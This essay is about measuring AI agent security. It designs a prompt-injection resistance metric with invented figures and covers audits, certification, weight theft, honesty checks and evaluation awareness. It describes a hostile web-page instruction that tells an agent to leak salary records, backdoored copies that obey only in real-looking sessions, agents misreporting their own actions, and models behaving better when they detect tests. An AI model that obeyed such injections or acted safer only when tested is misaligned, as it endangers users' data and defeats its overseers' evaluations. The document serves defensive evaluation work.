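| 4, very high | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The level measures the auditor's confidence in the conclusion, whether that conclusion is good or bad. A level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer's safeguards are poor. Customers who misread Common Criteria levels as grades of security could easily make the same mistake here. If one developer passes a level 1 audit and another has two serious findings in a level 2 audit, ranking them by level puts the second ahead, while ranking them by findings puts the first ahead. Neither ranking shows which developer is safer, because the first might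 have the same two problems and the level 1 auditor might have missed them.

Brundage and colleagues also warn that an accurate audit of one part of a company can be misleading about the whole. A developer may guard its public chatbot well but give its own staff a version of the same model with more permissions and fewer filters. Even the audited part can change when someone adds a tool or loosens a filter. They therefore want every finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

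In January 2026 they considered level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. No one seems to have tested whether audits at a higher level find more problems. A developer could test this by planting 20 faults in its systems and records and having separate teams audit it at levels 1 and 2. If both teams found eight, the extra access and cost of level 2 would have added very little. Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI models, and two work for an insurer that sells AI certification, so they may benefit if such audits become more common.

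That insurer is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), the AICPA's partner in the certification launched in October 2026. The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026) describes the certification as a SOC 2 audit combined with AIUC-1, AIUC's own standard for AI agents. The standard covers data protection, limits on what the agent may do, resistance to attack and prevention of errors, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Fieldguide Earns AIUC-1 Certification* (2026). AIUC itself approves the auditors.

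KPMG obtained an AIUC-1 certificate for an agent that interviews the firm's staff about their expertise. According to CFO Dive, a KPMG representative called the certificate "evidence of rigor" that doesn't eliminate risks. This is a fair description of any certificate.

Insurers could help validate audit results. An insurer that pays for an agent's failures loses money if its tests don't identify risky agents, and it could use its claims records to check whether they do. This works only if the company that sets the standard also bears the losses and publishes the kind of counts that are missing for Cyber Essentials. No such figures seem to exist for AI agents.

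### The case against a security meter

In *No Security Meter for AI* (2026), the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning argues that no benchmark can measure the security of an AI system. It says that security is a property of the whole system, that benchmarks leak into training data, and that a model that does well on security tasks isn't necessarily secure. It cites research from the University of California, Berkeley, which found that exploits could get nearly perfect scores on eight prominent benchmarks for AI agents without completing a single task.

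The institute compares AI security today with software security in 1998, when the industry relied on attacking finished products from outside to test them. Software firms later added code analysis, design reviews and development standards, and the institute recommends a similar emphasis on good processes for AI. But a record of good processes is also an audit result, and there is little evidence that such records predict fewer break-ins. The institute's argument is stronger against a single number for security than against a narrow claim about one attack on one system.

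*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, raises a different objection, that AI makes Goodhart's law worse because developers can feed test results straight into training. Teachers have to understand a test and change their lessons to teach to it, while a training program needs only the score. A model's parameters normally stay fixed during an evaluation, so the article exaggerates when it describes models as adapting while one is under way. The pressure to fit the test comes between versions, when the developer trains the next model knowing the earlier scores.

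The article suggests that evaluators report several measures that can be checked against one another, because a single score hides trade-offs. It also suggests giving every metric an expiry date, after which it should be disregarded unless someone shows that it still tracks the property. Signs that a metric is losing validity include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores and benchmark gains that don't show up in real use.

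### A metric for hostile instructions in web pages

A narrow metric that takes these objections into account is possible, at least for some properties. Suppose the payroll firm deploys an AI agent that answers employees' emails and can open web pages and look up salary records. An attacker might put a line on a page that tells any AI reading it to send the records to an outside address. This attack, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives the user's request and the page's text as one stream of words. The customer wants to know how well the agent resists it.

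The published result might look like this, with invented figures:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Attacker | Controls the text of one web page and has practised on the same agent for 40 hours |
| Setting | Agent version 4.1 with the firm's current permissions and filters |
| Success | A salary record leaves the firm |
| Success rate, one attempt per task | Team A 2% (12 of 600 tasks), team B 5% (30 of 600) |
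| Tasks with a success in ten attempts | Team A 9%, team B 22% |
| Ordinary tasks completed correctly | 91% |
| Weakened copies | All six scored worse than all six unaltered ones |
| Expiry | After six months, or at the next change of model, permissions or filters |

The testers attack a copy of the firm's whole system, including its filters, because the model alone might follow an instruction that a filter would have caught. They fill the copy with invented salary records. A simple program can then detect whether any of these records leave the system, so the testers don't need an AI judge to decide whether an attack succeeded.

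Some harms do need a judge, such as an agent giving an employee bad advice because of instructions on a page. Small errors by the judge then matter a lot. Suppose the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 3% of failures as successes, and the measured rate is 5%. Solving the formula for the true rate gives (0.05 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03), or about 2.3%, so more than half of the apparent successes would be the judge's mistakes.

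The firm draws the 600 tasks at random from requests the agent has handled, so common tasks appear about as often as they do in practice. Team A's 2% has a 95% confidence interval of about 1.0% to 3.5%, assuming the trials are independent. If the team used only ten tricks, each with 60 small variations, it would have learned much less about the tricks it didn't try.

The firm needs the ten-attempt figure because an attacker can try again, and the one-attempt average isn't enough to calculate it. If each attempt had a 2% chance of succeeding on every task, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 18% of tasks. If each attempt had a 20% chance on one task in ten and no chance on the rest, the average would still be 2%, but ten attempts would succeed at least once on only 9% of tasks. Team A's results fit the second pattern, which suggests the firm should look for a few vulnerable tasks,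 perhaps those that involve opening attachments.

Attacks would have a success rate of zero against an agent that refuses to open any web page. Measuring the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes would reveal this refusal, and the testers should include harmless pages that look suspicious.

Two teams attack the same tasks without conferring. Someone other than the agent's developer assigns them and pays each a fixed fee, as in the Gujarat experiment. If team A had worked alone, the firm would have reported 2%. The difference between 2% and 5% is too large to be due to chance, so the metric partly measures the testers' skill. A real attacker will use whichever approach works, so the firm should plan for the higher figure and expect that a third team might exceed it.

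**Planted weaknesses** show whether the metric responds to security at all. The firm makes six copies of the system, each with a known weakness, such as a disabled filter or a model trained to obey text in a certain format. It mixes them with six unaltered copies and doesn't tell the teams which are which. If the metric were unrelated to the weaknesses, the chance of all six weakened copies scoring worse than every unaltered copy would be 1 in 924. The spread of scores among the unaltered copies also shows how much the metric varies when nothing has changed.

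For a customer, the most important test of a metric is whether it predicts incidents, but one firm will see few of them. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting the difference between an agent with a true failure rate of 2% and one with a rate of 5%, researchers need to observe each agent on about 585 hostile pages. If a firm's agent encounters ten hostile pages a month, one firm would need almost five years to observe that many. Sixty firms using each agent would need about a month.

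The firms would have to count hostile pages as well as failures, because a popular agent attracts more attacks. They could store the pages their agents read and search them later with better detection tools. They should also inspect a random sample of sessions, since nobody complains when an agent quietly sends a record to a stranger.

If the agents that scored worse in the tests don't fail more often per hostile page, the tests may be using attacks that real attackers don't use.

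Repeating the same attacks after each update makes versions comparable, but the developer may train the agent to resist exactly those attacks. If the old attacks' success rate drops from 5% to 0.5% while newly written attacks still succeed 5% of the time, the drop is little evidence that the agent can resist new attackers. The teams should therefore write new attacks for each version and run them on the previous version too. If the new attacks succeed on 5% of tasks with the new version and 12% with the old one, the agent has improved, even though the published rate has stayed at 5% because the attackers have also improved.

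### Stolen weights and undetected lies

This design depends on outcomes that somebody can eventually see, and other properties produce fewer of them. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Copying leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice the theft. Brundage and colleagues know of at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen, and they think many similar cases have probably never become public.

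There are also too few developers to test statistically whether audit results predict security. If ten companies each had a 5% chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year, about five thefts would occur in a decade, and perhaps two would become known. Two cases are too few to determine whether companies with better audit results are safer.

Simulated thefts would have to supply most of the evidence. A developer could store a worthless file of the same size beside the real weights, under the same protection, and hire teams to copy it. Any report of the result would have to include the teams' budget, time and starting access, for instance $2 million, three months and one employee's login. Even if five attempts all failed, the true success rate could be as high as 45% (one-sided 95% limit). The failures would also be weak evidence about whether the weights are safe from a foreign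 intelligence service that can bribe staff or spend ten times as much.

Honesty is even harder to measure, because a false statement is a lie only if the model has information to the contrary and makes it anyway. An evaluator who finds a false statement must therefore rule out a simple mistake. Incident records are also misleading because people miss skilful lies, so a model that deceives well could have a cleaner record than one that lies clumsily.

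Narrower claims are again more promising. An agent's statements about its own actions, such as "I ran the tests and they all passed", are easy to check against the computer's logs. An evaluator could take 1,000 such statements from real work and publish the share that conflict with the logs. Evaluators can also put a fact in a model's private instructions, along with a reason to hide it, and then ask the model about that fact. The first measure covers only one kind of statement, and the second depends on an artificial situation that the model may recognise as a test.

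### When a model recognises a test

The Issues in Science and Technology article compares this problem with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can pick up on signs of a test without anyone having intended it. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from evaluations and some from real use. The best model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Newer models are probably better at recognizing tests.

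An agent's ability to recognise tests biases the results only if it changes the agent's behaviour, which can happen without any intention to deceive. A test page with an invented company name and a crude instruction may make an agent more cautious than a real page would. Suppose the agent recognises 80% of the tests and resists every attack in those tests, but obeys 5% of hostile instructions in unrecognised tests and in real use. The measured attack success rate is then 0.2 × 5% = 1%, while real attackers succeed 5% of the time. Running more tests of the same kind would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 5%.

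An update can also make the agent seem safer when the agent has only become better at recognising tests. If it now recognises 96% of them, the measured rate falls from 1% to 0.2% while the real rate stays at 5%. Comparing versions is normally the most useful part of repeating a test, but auditors can't trust the comparison until they have checked how often each version recognises tests.

Evaluators can check whether a model recognises tests by mixing test sessions with real ones and asking it which are which. If it sorts them correctly, the tests are recognisable, but failure is weaker evidence that they aren't, since the model might react to signs that it doesn't report. Evaluators can make recognition harder by starting from stored sessions and real pages and changing only the hostile line. They can also compare test results with what the agent did when it met real hostile pages, which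 is another reason to follow incidents.

The planted-weakness test can also check whether a model can tell the teams' tests from real use. The developer could train one of the copies to obey hostile instructions only when a session looks real, for example when the email addresses belong to actual companies. If that copy scores as well as the unaltered ones, the teams' tests don't look enough like real use, and good scores for the other copies are less trustworthy.
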